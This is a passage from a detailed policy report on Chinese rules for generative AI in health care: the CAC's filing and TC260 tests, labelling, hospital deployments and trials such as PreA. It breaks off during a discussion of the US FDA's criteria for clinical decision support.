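A developer that makes no medical claim for its chatbot may escape device registration, but it must still follow the CAC's rules if it offers the chatbot to the public. The main ones are the interim measures on generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. As a departmental rule, they outrank the NHC's 2022 supervision rules for online care. In June 2026 Chambers still listed them among the basic AI rules for digital health companies.

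The CAC issued the measures with six other bodies, including the education, science and industry ministries. Neither the NHC nor the NMPA signed them. Article 1, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, bases the measures on four laws, which cover cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. No article deals with medical advice, but Article 4 forbids discrimination on several grounds, including health, and bars services from endangering other people's physical or mental health.

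### Who counts as the public

Article 2 covers services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The CAC made this exemption explicit after public comments on its April 2023 draft. Duan, Cai and Jin expected the exemption to reassure companies that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently (*平衡与发展*, a 2023 note from the law firm Han Kun).

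| Tool | Do the measures apply? | Filing with the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that drafts records for a hospital's own doctors | No | None |
| Hospital chatbot that questions patients | Almost certainly | Yes in practice, or a simpler registration if it runs on a filed model |
| Consumer health app | Yes | The same |

The measures do not apply to a hospital's internal assistant, however much harm it could do. A model on the hospital's own servers is exempt when it proposes valsartan to a doctor, but the same model would be covered if it told a patient about diet. The exemption is less certain if the assistant also writes advice that the hospital sends to patients automatically, because patients then receive generated text that no doctor has read, which looks much more like a service offered to the public.

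A hospital chatbot open only to registered patients probably still serves "the public", since anyone can register. The measures also define a provider broadly. According to the official questions and answers about them, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the measures concern models that can generate content and the organisations that offer services with them. Article 22 includes organisations that offer these services through a programming interface, so both the hospital and the company that supplies its model could be providers.

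Other rules can apply at the same time. Chambers gives the example of an AI symptom checker inside an internet hospital, which may fall under the rules on devices, online care, personal information and algorithms. A hospital exempt from the CAC's measures must still follow any other rules that apply to it.

### Accuracy and complaints

The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet. The final Article 4 instead requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable. Article 10 requires providers to tell users who the service is for and what uses it suits.

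The softer accuracy duty is realistic but hard to apply to a particular answer. If a company halves the rate at which its chatbot gives wrong doses, it has taken an effective measure, and a user who receives one of the remaining wrong doses would struggle to show a breach. The clause on physical and mental health might offer that user a better argument, but its general wording leaves unclear whether an accidental error by a model counts as endangering someone.

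Article 15 requires providers to set up a convenient way to complain, publish their process and time limit for handling complaints, and tell complainants the result. Providers choose the time limit themselves. Users can also complain to the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for example, by retraining it), and report the matter. A wrong dose is not obviously "illegal content", so a company could treat it as an ordinary quality problem and not report it.

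This procedure works best for errors that users can see, such as insults. A woman who takes valsartan because a chatbot never asked about pregnancy may learn of the problem months later, from a doctor, and may not connect it to the chatbot. The maker of a registered device has to monitor and report adverse events, but the interim measures contain no equivalent requirement for medical harm.

Most penalties come from the laws on which the measures are based. Where those laws provide none, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can also order it to suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious. The final text dropped the draft's fines (PwC, 2023, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*), but suspension would probably harm a popular health app more than those modest fines would have.

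### What the security assessment tests

Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice, the CAC has applied this requirement broadly to public chatbots, even though a private conversation about blood pressure has little to do with public opinion or social mobilisation.

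A company that trains or adapts its own model goes through the full filing. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed can usually register with the local cyberspace office instead, and must display the model's name and filing number. Most hospitals would find the second route easier. With that route, however, the main tests take place before the hospital writes its instructions for the model or connects it to patient records, and either step can change the model's answers.

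The CAC's reviewers refer to *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a set of basic security requirements from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It lists 31 kinds of risk. Most concern politically or socially prohibited content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, and violations of other people's rights. Two apply to fields that need extra security, such as medical information. One is content so inaccurate that it seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. The other is content that has no serious errors but doesn't help the user.

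The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each kind of prohibited content and discrimination, but only 20 for each of the other risks, including the two that mention medicine.

A bank of the minimum size could therefore contain just 40 questions on those two risks, or 2% of the total:

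- expected number in a sample of 1,000 = 1,000 × 40 ÷ 2,000 = 20
- loss if the model fails all of them = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2 percentage points

A model could fail all 40 of these questions and still pass comfortably. Some of the 40 might also be about finance or psychological counselling, which the document groups with medicine. A company building a medical product would presumably ask many more medical questions, but the minimum does not require it to. The threshold for inaccuracy is also high, because an answer must contradict scientific common sense to count as inaccurate, and a dangerous error such as a doubled dose hardly does.

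A model must also refuse to answer at least 95% of the questions in a test bank on prohibited content and discrimination. The test doesn't require a model to refuse when a user asks how much of a prescription drug to take.

Under TC260's requirements, providers must show that generative AI is necessary, suitable and safe in each field they serve, and must adopt protections that match the risk when they offer medical information. This is the part of the filing closest to a clinical question, and a strict reviewer could use it to ask for medical evidence, but it sets no clinical measure or pass mark. The requirements have since become a recommended national standard with the same name, GB/T 45654-2025.

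The filing covers data in more detail, although a chatbot could meet all the data requirements and still recommend the wrong drug. Providers must use lawful sources of training data and, under the basic requirements, sample the data for prohibited material. What a user types about an illness is sensitive personal information. According to Chambers, a company needs separate consent to process it and must assess the effect on privacy.

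### Labels on AI-generated answers

In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies issued measures, effective 1 September 2025, on labelling AI-generated content. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical details. The measures require an explicit label that people can see or hear and an implicit label in the file's metadata. For text, the explicit label can be a notice at the beginning, middle or end, or in the chat window around it. The implicit label marks the content as AI-generated, identifies the service provider and includes a reference number.

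Labels matter more when people share a chatbot's advice elsewhere. A user who posts an AI-written guide to blood-pressure tablets on social media must declare that AI produced it. The platform must check the metadata and warn readers. If the metadata is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content. These labels should help readers who might otherwise think a doctor wrote the guide.

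The same label appears whether an answer gives the correct dose or a wrong one, so readers can't use it to judge the advice. They may also stop noticing it if they see it on every answer. The label can be lost when a doctor copies a model's explanation into a message to a patient, who then sees it as coming from the doctor. The labelling measures are directed at AI services, content platforms and people who publish online, so they probably don't cover such a message.

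### TC260's draft guide for health care

TC260 also issued the June 2026 draft security guide for AI in health care, with comments due by 24 June. According to LexisNexis, the draft would require doctors to review and confirm everything the AI produces, including suggested diagnoses and treatment plans. Doctors should consider the patient's medical history and lifestyle and not rely on the system blindly. Patients should be told how much AI is involved in their care and may refuse its use.

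In the blood-pressure case, the doctor would have to confirm both the model's summary and the proposal to add valsartan, whereas Article 21 of the 2022 supervision rules concerns only the prescription. The doctor could still miss something the summary left out, such as last year's potassium result.

The right to be told could be more useful than a general label, depending on how hospitals carry it out. The woman would learn little from a label reading "This hospital uses AI," but more from a notice that a model will ask the questions and a doctor will read its summary before deciding on treatment. The hospital also needs a doctor or nurse who can take her history if she refuses the model. Otherwise she can refuse only by going to a clinic, which may take her half a day.

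The draft is not binding, and finalising it would give it little binding force. It belongs to a series of "practice guides", which TC260's secretariat writes to publicise standards and advise organisations on applying them. A health authority could still copy its terms into a binding rule, and a court might consider it when deciding what a careful hospital would have done.

The draft was not final by late July. *六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a self-published post on Sina, reports that a TC260 working group met on 18 July and voted on whether to send six sector documents, including one on health, out for public comment. The post calls them national "guiding technical documents", which are more formal than practice guides but still voluntary. The health document is probably a new version of the June draft, though the post does not link the two.

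*人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a January draft of the general guide in the same series, sets out what a hospital would have to do besides having doctors confirm outputs. It covers the whole life of an AI system. An organisation would name one person with primary responsibility and record key decisions, such as which model it chose. It would also plan how to take over from the system, return to an older version or shut it down, and would repeat the safety tests every year. For systems that generate content, the tests should cover false and inaccurate answers, but the required accuracy depends on what the application needs.

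The same draft makes an unusual proposal on compensation. It acknowledges that hallucination and the difficulty of explaining a model's output make it hard to decide who is at fault, so it encourages organisations to arrange relief for serious injuries in advance and to pay it immediately, without conditions. This would help patients who cannot prove fault under the Civil Code. But the schemes would be voluntary, and a hospital might worry that a prompt payment would look like an admission of fault.

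The general guide sorts AI applications into five levels of risk, from low to "especially major", and would require everyone who builds or runs a system to have safety capabilities at least as high as its risk level. A small clinic might then have to hand its chatbot to a better-equipped operator or go without a chatbot. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) summarises a separate TC260 draft of 15 July that sets out steps for classifying applications.

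### Other rules and standards from 2026

On 2 April 2026, ten departments, including the NHC, issued trial measures on ethics review for AI. A company announcement on China.com, *智慧眼肖要林参编《医疗人工智能应用数据安全与隐私保护规范》标准* (2026), reports that the measures encourage medical institutions to help write and test ethical standards. In response, an industry association started work on a standard for medical AI, but that standard covers data security and privacy. Ethics review could in principle address clinical harm, because a review committee can ask what happens to patients when the system is wrong.

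TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September under the CAC's guidance, describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Its separate appendix on the risks of agents, programs that plan and act for a user, is relevant to health apps that can book an appointment or order medicine after giving advice. The framework is guidance, but the working group also discussed a mandatory national standard on agent security at its July meeting. If TC260 completes the standard, health apps that act for their users would face binding requirements that a plain chatbot does not.

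### Asking a consumer assistant for a dose

Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, launched a health assistant called AQ in June 2025 and renamed it Afu that December. It answers health questions, explains test reports and connects users to doctors. Ant also helped draft TC260's general guide, with the NHC's statistics centre, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. Companies often help write Chinese standards. They know how the products work, but they also have an interest in requirements they can already meet.

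The line between health information and diagnosis comes from the implementing rules for the general regulation on medical institutions, not from the CAC's measures. The rules define diagnosis and treatment as judging a disease through examinations, and using drugs, devices or surgery to cure or relieve it. Only a licensed medical institution may do this. An organisation that practises without a licence faces a fine of five to twenty times its illegal income, with a minimum of 50,000 yuan. A company without a licence therefore has good reason to call its chatbot's answers "health information".

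Suppose the woman with high blood pressure leaves the hospital's app and asks a consumer assistant like Afu for the usual adult dose of valsartan. The assistant can repeat the package insert, which generally gives 80 mg once a day. Anyone can look this up, and it isn't a judgement about her. A good answer would also mention the pregnancy risk and the need for a prescription.

She might instead write that she takes amlodipine, her readings are "a bit high lately", and she wants to know how much valsartan to add. If the assistant replies "add 80 mg a day", it has judged that her condition needs more treatment and has chosen the drug and dose. That looks like treatment under the definition, even with a notice that the answer is "for reference only". Ant could argue that software is not practising medicine when the user decides what to do. The definition was written for people and institutions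 and does not settle this question.

It is safer for the assistant to ask for her actual readings, ask about pregnancy and kidney disease, explain why the choice depends on the answers, and refer her to a doctor. The usual rules for internet hospitals then apply, including the ban on automatic prescriptions if the assistant has drafted anything for the doctor.

Refusing to discuss doses at all would lower the company's risk of breaking the rules, but it would not always protect the user. Someone who has just taken two tablets by mistake needs to know whether to seek help. A person with an old box of valsartan at home may also take it without any advice, because he or she does not have to go to a pharmacy first. The assistant has to distinguish these requests using what the user writes, and Niu and colleagues found that models often fail to ask follow-up questions.

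The two TC260 drafts would limit personal advice. Under the general guide, organisations should prevent answers outside the service's scope, so an app that describes itself as an information service should not produce treatment plans. If the health guide's requirement that doctors confirm treatment plans covered consumer apps, a doctor would have to approve the answer "add 80 mg a day" before the woman saw it. But the draft seems to have been written for care in which a doctor is already involved, and an app has no doctor until the user asks for one.

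The line is harder to keep when the assistant also directs users to a pharmacy. The Advertising Law bars companies from advertising prescription drugs to the general public, so a paid recommendation for a brand of valsartan would be illegal however the assistant phrased it. An unpaid recommendation that increases sales on the same platform is harder to challenge. The authorities would need to review many conversations to find a pattern, and the interim measures do not require a provider to publish how often its assistant names a drug or a dose.

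### Attempts to measure medical safety

Some voluntary and local standards go further than the CAC's filing. The Internet Society of China's *医疗健康行业智能体 健康咨询技术要求* (2025) sets technical requirements for AI agents that give health advice, including how complete their functions must be. It took effect on 26 January 2026. As a group standard, it binds only those who choose to adopt it.

Shenzhen's health commission has proposed 18 indicators for judging medical AI in the city. They cover medical safety, suitability for use and health benefit, as well as data security, privacy and the risks of generated content, which also concern the CAC. The commission's explanatory notes, *《医学人工智能治理综合评价指标体系》解读*, describe the system as guidance for evaluating both AI already in use and its potential effects. The system is not a licence that a product needs before patients can use it.

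According to the notes, Shenzhen also wanted its own system because, in April 2025, its medical institutions were evaluating AI in different ways, which made the results hard to manage across the city. The city also had no effective way to monitor the risks and give early warning. Hospitals that had bought similar models could have been seeing the same errors without knowing that others were too.

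## How Chinese hospitals and clinics use and test generative AI

Since 2024, national policy has encouraged hospitals to adopt AI, with much more guidance on where to use it than on how to test it. Hospitals have adopted it quickly, but there is still little published evidence of its effects on patients.

### What the government asks for

The 84 uses in the NHC's reference guide of November 2024 go well beyond diagnosis. The Wire China highlights acupuncture robots, chatbot therapy and tracking children who have missed vaccinations. The guide also has an entry for hospital parking.

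The guide has an entry for nearly everything the software does in the blood-pressure case. One covers "pre-consultation", in which a program questions patients before they see the doctor and drafts a record for the doctor to consult or copy from. Others cover writing medical records, recommending medicines, and checking a prescription before the patient pays. In all of them the software assists a doctor or, for the prescription check, a pharmacist. The entries list benefits, such as less time spent typing, but set no accuracy threshold and describe no test that a hospital should run before using the software.

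A year later, the NHC and four other bodies set targets based on this list in their "AI + healthcare" opinions, *关于促进和规范“人工智能+医疗卫生”应用发展的实施意见* (2025). The opinions are dated 20 October 2025 and were published on 4 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). "Opinions" are a common form of Chinese policy document, and these probably rank as a normative document because the five bodies' general offices issued them.

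Under the opinions, medical institutions should use AI widely by 2027 in primary-care diagnosis and treatment, specialist decisions, and patient services. The opinions also call for shared health datasets, models for particular diseases, and national bases for trying out medical AI. By 2030, AI assistance should reach essentially all primary-care institutions, which include community and village clinics. Hospitals in the upper two of China's three grades should by then generally use AI to read images and support clinical decisions.

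A county can meet these targets by installing software, regardless of how often the software is wrong, how often doctors correct it, or whether patients get better. Deployment is much easier to measure than any of these, but local officials who must reach a coverage target have little reason to delay a weak product.

For primary care, the opinions call for an assistant that helps doctors with diagnosis, prescription review, follow-up and traditional Chinese medicine. For hospitals, they promote software that checks prescriptions in advance and helps pharmacies dispense medicines. They do not repeat the ban on automatic prescriptions or specify who must confirm the software's suggestions, so other rules have to set those limits.

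The policy continues in the State Council's health plan for the years to 2030, issued on 7 July 2026, which lists digital and intelligent technology among the forces that should drive health service reform.

### Which supervision clauses are in effect

The opinions also include a short section on supervision. Some rules or institutions now support its main requirements, but many of those rules and institutions come from other agencies or predate the opinions.

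| What the opinions call for | What exists |
|---|---|
| Managing AI by users, purpose and level of risk, with assessment standards to match | Device classes, for software that counts as a device; a draft five-level scheme from TC260 |
| Filing of medical large models | The CAC's filing, for services offered to the public |
| Testing and validation of large-model applications | A national pilot base in Guangzhou; local guidance such as Shenzhen's 18 indicators |
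| Continuous monitoring and early warning | Adverse-event reporting and inspections, for registered devices |

Filing is the most firmly established control because the CAC required it before the opinions appeared. The monitoring rules for registered devices are reasonably good as written, and the NMPA added inspection points for AI in November 2026. Neither control covers a hospital's internal general-purpose model, so oversight of that model depends largely on the testing clause, which is the least developed.

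The Guangzhou base is the most concrete step towards national testing. Under the opinions, such bases should provide computing power, data and models, and validate applications before wider use. 蔡 (2026), in *国家人工智能应用中试基地（医疗领域）形成84个垂类模型矩阵*, reports that the base has produced 84 specialised models since July 2025, for clinical care, public health and services to the public. (The match with the 84 uses in the NHC's guide seems to be a coincidence.) The number of models that failed validation would be more informative, because it would show whether the base rejects weak products.

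Regional plans suggest that hospitals will deploy AI while systems for validating it are still being built. Xinjiang's plan for 2026 to 2028 (新疆维吾尔自治区卫生健康委员会, *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*) calls for decision support in every top-grade hospital in the region. It lists systems for governing and validating models as still to be built. It also calls for institutions to create approval and tracing procedures that cover AI before, during and after use.

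Gan Ge, who heads the NHC's institute for hospital management, wrote in People's Daily that evaluations should focus on whether AI improves care, allocates resources better and controls costs. In *推动人工智能更好赋能卫生健康治理* (2026), Gan warns against building systems but neglecting their use, and calls for better human review, tracing of responsibility and correction of errors. Gan was writing mainly about AI in hospital management and regulation, but the advice applies at least as well to clinical software.

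### How far primary-care software has spread

By August 2026, decision-support software for general practitioners had reached 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, plus 21 districts of Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing. This software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and leaves the decision to the doctor. *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (央视新闻, 2026) reports these NHC figures and counts 19 kinds of AI application in primary care. Software for managing patients had reached 578 counties and districts in 16 provinces, plus 14 districts of the four cities.

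China has roughly 2,800 county-level divisions, so the 921 with decision support are about a third of the total. Reaching nearly all of them by 2030 looks feasible because a province can install software across its clinics quickly. But a county could count as covered even if only some of its clinics have the software or its doctors ignore it. The figures probably also include older programs that match symptoms to a fixed knowledge base, so they are a poor measure of generative AI use.

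Under the NHC's guide, such an assistant should combine the patient's complaint, history, examination and test results, then suggest possible diagnoses, further tests, medicines or a referral. It should also check the prescription and help write the record. The general practitioner makes the decision.

A useful trial would compare clinics that have the assistant with similar clinics still waiting for it. The staged rollout makes this unusually easy, because provinces could choose at random which counties go first. Researchers could then count missed referrals, unsuitable prescriptions and hospital admissions in both groups. The coverage figures include none of these outcomes, and the trial will become harder to run as the remaining counties install the software.

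### The rush to DeepSeek

Hospitals moved even faster than clinics. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and hospitals could download it for free, adapt it and run it on their own servers. This appealed to hospitals that want to keep patient records on site.

Counts of the hospitals involved differ widely. Shen gives a figure of at least 300 by early March 2025 in *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) counted nearly 90 that April, but included only top-grade hospitals. The Wire China cites a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May. Hospitals announce these projects themselves, so the totals depend on where a researcher looks and what counts as a deployment.

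The most careful count covers a smaller group, China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched these hospitals' websites and official WeChat accounts and found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 hospitals by late June 2025. The first dated from 10 February, and within a month there were 37 deployments in 33 hospitals. The first study of DeepSeek's performance in health care came out on 28 February, and only one more followed before April.

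Many hospitals planned to use the model for medical decisions as well as for paperwork:

| Intended use | Deployments (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Helping to make a diagnosis | 35 |
| Writing clinical records | 29 |
| Coordinating appointments | 28 |
| Recommending treatment or medicines | 23 |

Only 21 of the 58 announcements mentioned any assessment before deployment, and 13 gave a result, usually an accuracy figure. None explained how the hospital had tested the model, which cases it had used, or how it had calculated the figure. More than half did not specify which version of DeepSeek the hospital was using. A doctor can learn very little from an accuracy of 95% without knowing which cases were tested, because they might all have been easy.

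Hospitals may have done more testing than they described in their WeChat announcements, which aren't technical reports. Even so, the announcements were much more positive than the research. Jiang and colleagues compared them with 27 studies of DeepSeek in health care. Thirteen of the studies reported inappropriate recommendations as a risk, but the announcements did so for only one of the 58 hospital deployments.

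The studies cannot replace local testing either. Half of them used 21 cases or fewer, most used invented cases, and none tested a model that any of these hospitals had deployed. A hospital's own instructions and links to patient records may also make its version perform better or worse than the versions studied.

### Warnings about speed

In April 2025 the medical journal JAMA published a paper in which Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua Medicine, and other researchers questioned whether hospitals were adopting DeepSeek too fast. According to Shen, their main concern was that the model produces "plausible but factually incorrect outputs", which could create serious clinical risk. Some doctors might trust these outputs too readily, while more cautious doctors would have to verify them, often with little time.

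The researchers also saw a drawback in running the model on a hospital's own servers. This protects privacy in one respect, but it makes each hospital responsible for security that many lack the systems to manage. Commercial and professional rivalry may have added to the haste. According to Taipei Times (2025), the paper described hospitals as under pressure from "social media discourse" to install DeepSeek.

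The warning matters most for the 23 deployments that recommended treatment or medicines, because a model that recommends drugs is much more dangerous than one that books appointments. In those hospitals, a doctor could receive a wrong but plausible suggestion, such as valsartan, before anyone outside the project had seen how the hospital tested the model. Fast adoption does not prove that patients were harmed.

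### What doctors do with it

By late 2026, hospitals were mostly using large models for pre-consultation and writing records, Chen Xiuyuan, a thoracic surgeon at Peking University People's Hospital, told the business news outlet Yicai. Chen can speak only for the hospitals he knows, but these uses look more modest than those hospitals announced in early 2025, perhaps because doctors did not find all the announced uses helpful.

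Even record-writing is difficult, because software that turns a spoken consultation into a record can't include what the doctor leaves unsaid. In Lin Zhiyin's *评测成绩亮眼，为何医疗大模型还走不进医院* (2026), Chen gives the example of a surgeon who suspects lung cancer after looking at a CT report but may not say so aloud. The surgeon has to change how he or she talks to patients or add the suspicion to the record afterwards. Only some doctors adapt to this.

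The length of the output is another obstacle. Chen says that doctors have the energy to read 400 or 500 characters, but that a text of several thousand has almost no practical value in a clinic. Developers have a reason to make the output long, because a fuller answer is less likely to omit something. But a busy doctor may not read far enough to see a warning about potassium on the sixth page.

Chen's larger question is who reviews the software's conclusions. Hospitals already protect patients through several layers of checking. Keeping them all and adding a check on the AI gives staff more work, but a hospital that drops a layer to save time needs evidence that the software is at least as good as the person it replaced.

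Gu Jinjie, the chief technology officer of Ant Group's health business, told Lin that many of the machines hospitals bought with AI models preinstalled ended up idle because the models were so large and expensive to run. Gu was promoting a smaller model at the time, so he had an interest in saying this. Chen independently said that many hospitals' computers could not serve thousands of users at once.

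### Agent Hospital, in simulation and in clinics

Agent Hospital began as a simulated hospital in which language models played the patients, nurses and doctors. Li Junkai and colleagues at Tsinghua University described it in a 2024 paper of the same name. The simulated doctors learned from their successes and mistakes. After treating about ten thousand simulated patients, they correctly answered 93.06% of a set of medical-exam questions on respiratory disease.

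This is a good result on a narrow task. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, whereas the woman with high blood pressure leaves most of them out. The simulated patients may also have been more orderly than real ones, because a model generated them. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the system would treat someone who forgets to mention a medicine.

Tsinghua has since introduced the system in real hospitals, six in Beijing and two in Guangxi. *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* (Wei, 2026) describes how an 80-year-old patient surnamed Ye uses it. Ye types in her symptoms at home, uploads old prescriptions and test reports, and receives a preliminary assessment before her visit. The system also compiles her history, writes records, flags possible risks, and gives her guidance after the appointment. Doctors and hospital managers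 have their own versions.

Doctors still see the patients, and the developers describe the system as an aid to diagnosis and follow-up. But Ye receives the preliminary assessment at home, before a doctor can correct it. If it wrongly reassured her, she might cancel the visit, and the doctor would never learn of the mistake. A proper evaluation would therefore have to follow people who used the system and did not come in.

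The latest phase is open to the general public, while earlier phases involved medical professionals and university staff. The researchers want to learn how the system works for people with different incomes, levels of education and familiarity with technology. This matters because a retired professor and a farmer may describe the same chest pain differently. Wei's February 2026 report contains patients' impressions and the developers' aims, but no figures for accuracy, missed diagnoses or health outcomes. Ye feels better prepared and less anxious, though she wonders who would be liable if a recommendation harmed her.

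### The AI hospital in Boao

On 26 March 2026, an "AI hospital" opened in Boao, on Hainan island, with money from several Chinese companies. Global Times' *From cure to care* (2026) reports that it was China's first. The hospital is in a special medical zone where patients can get some foreign drugs and devices that regulators have not yet approved for the rest of the country.

The hospital's software tracks new drugs and devices around the world, looks for patients whose conditions match them, and suggests treatment plans. Patients consult a doctor near home, travel to the zone for treatment, and return home for follow-up. Zhang Bangqun, the general manager, said the aim was to let the right medicine "find" the right patients.

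That could help someone with a rare cancer who would otherwise spend months asking hospital after hospital. But a system that starts with new medicines and searches for people to take them also resembles marketing, and it may recommend those medicines too often. Patients would be safer if the doctor who confirmed each match had no financial interest in it. Global Times explains how the matching works but does not say who confirms a match.

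The article's figures of more than 200,000 patients served and over 500 foreign drugs and devices introduced are for the whole zone up to January 2026, before the AI hospital existed. There are no results yet for patients whom the software matched. The most useful results would be the share of matches that an independent specialist rejects and how the accepted patients fare compared with similar patients on standard treatment.

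The term "AI hospital" has no settled definition. In a statement released on the same day as the Boao opening, experts at a Beijing forum defined it as a model of care that builds AI into every stage and connects physical hospitals with online services. They called this an ideal that nobody has fully achieved. By that standard, Boao's hospital and Agent Hospital are both early attempts.

### A randomised trial before the specialist visit

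*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence from a trial of PreA, a pre-consultation chatbot, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres. PreA questioned patients before the appointment and wrote a report for the specialist, who then saw the patient and made the decisions.

The trial randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. If patients had chosen for themselves, those who used the chatbot might have been younger or healthier than those who refused, which could have made it look better than it is.

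| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Coordination of care, rated by doctors out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |

At 1.27 minutes saved per patient, a specialist who sees 60 patients in a day would gain about 76 minutes. The ratings should be treated with more caution, because a doctor who has a report knows that the patient has used the chatbot and may give a higher score partly for that reason.

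These outcomes do not show whether the shorter consultations were as safe. The doctor may have saved time by not repeating questions that PreA had already asked, which would be a real gain, or by relying on a summary with something missing. Niu and colleagues found that models often omitted past medical history from simulated interviews. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the reports with full histories and follow the patients for later complications or changes of diagnosis.

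The trial is still far more informative than a hospital's announcement, because it had a comparison group and measured what happened with real patients. It supports using a chatbot to prepare for a visit, but gives much weaker support for letting a model choose medicines, which it was not designed to test.

Hospitals also report results from software that reads images or monitors vital signs. Dong Xiaohong's *从辅助诊断到“人机共智”，AI医疗如何健康规范发展* (2026), a Xinhua article, cites a dentist in Chengdu who puts the accuracy of the hospital's image-reading software at 80% to 90%. A hospital in Zhejiang says AI has cut the time to confirm a dangerous tear or bleed in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, to under two hours. These figures come from the hospitals themselves, have no comparison group, and don't measure how well a language model handles a conversation.

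### Who pays for AI

Chinese hospitals cannot charge patients separately for AI-assisted diagnosis. The National Healthcare Security Administration, which sets the framework for medical prices, began to include AI in its price guidelines in November 2024. In radiology, for example, the guidelines treat AI assistance as another way to deliver an existing service, so a hospital can charge only the normal price for a scan that AI helps to read.

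The rule protects patients from paying for something that may not help them and removes an incentive to run AI on every scan just to collect the fee. Hospitals also have to recover the cost in other ways. A hospital manager told Dong that developing an AI system can easily cost several million yuan. Without income from the system, hospitals treat it as a nice extra and have little reason to update it on a large scale.

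The size of the hospital makes a large difference. Suppose a city hospital spends 2 million yuan on a system, uses it for five years and reads 100,000 scans a year:

- cost per scan = 2,000,000 ÷ (5 × 100,000) = 4 yuan

If the software saves a radiologist even a minute or two per scan, the hospital might save more than it spends. A small clinic that spends 100,000 yuan over the same period and has 2,000 suitable patients a year pays 10 yuan per patient, and the software may not save its doctors any time. Managers of primary-care institutions told Dong that their institutions see a narrow range of diseases and that they find the running costs discouraging.

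This helps explain why hospitals favour software that writes records or questions patients before a visit. Both can save staff time at every visit, so a hospital can benefit without charging a new fee. A program that catches rare, dangerous drug combinations may do more for patients, but most of the savings go to patients and insurers, who would otherwise pay for the complications.

The effect on upkeep is probably more serious than the effect on adoption. A government grant or a free model can get software into a clinic, but someone has to keep paying for computing power, security, testing and new drug information. If the money runs out, the clinic may keep using a model whose advice on valsartan is two years old, and this would still count towards the 2030 coverage target.

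Xinjiang encourages institutions to rent AI or buy it as a service instead of building it themselves. A rental contract can spread the cost over several years and require the supplier to maintain the model. But the hospital needs the right to test each new version before its doctors use it. Xinjiang also offers money to hospitals it designates as AI demonstration sites, which will help those hospitals more than the clinics with the smallest budgets.

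Doctors interviewed by Dong want the insurance authorities to examine whether AI saves the insurance fund money and to improve how they pay for AI. The opinions also call for supporting policies on pricing and payment, but don't set a price. Insurers could pay extra only for software that has reduced errors or complications in a trial. That would give companies a reason to run trials like Tao and colleagues' and to measure the health outcomes that most current projects leave out.

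## The United States: FDA device rules and state prescribing pilots

In the United States, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, much as the NMPA does in China, while the states license doctors and decide who may prescribe. China's rules for online care explicitly ban AI prescribing, but no US federal rule does, which leaves room for states to experiment. In Utah, software now renews some prescriptions and issues new ones for acne.

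### Decision support that is not a device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, software must meet all four conditions below. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains them. The FDA gives its own reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that replaced a 2022 version on 6 January.

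| The software must be intended to | How a language model fares |
|---|---|
| Work without acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from measuring equipment | Passes if it reads only text; fails if it reads scans or heart tracings |
| Display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines | Usually passes |
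| Support a health care professional, or give one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Can pass if a doctor uses it; fails if it advises patients |
| Let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation and not rely primarily on it | Uncertain |

The FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information, so a model may read last year's potassium level in the record without failing the first condition. Repeated measurements can form a "pattern", however, so a model that analyses weeks of readings from a home blood-pressure monitor might be a device. China's classification principles are less clear about single laboratory results.

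For the second condition, the information should come from sources clinicians recognise. A model that retrieves a published guideline and answers from it meets this condition better than one that relies on whatever its developer collected from the internet.

The third condition limits who the software can be for and how it can present recommendations. Software for patients and caregivers is generally a device, according to a summary by CITI Program, a research training provider. Under the 2022 guidance, software for professionals was supposed to offer options, and a single specific recommendation was a sign that it was a device. The FDA relaxed this in its January revision and now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception would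 not clearly cover a model that proposes only valsartan, because several other drugs could also be added to amlodipine.

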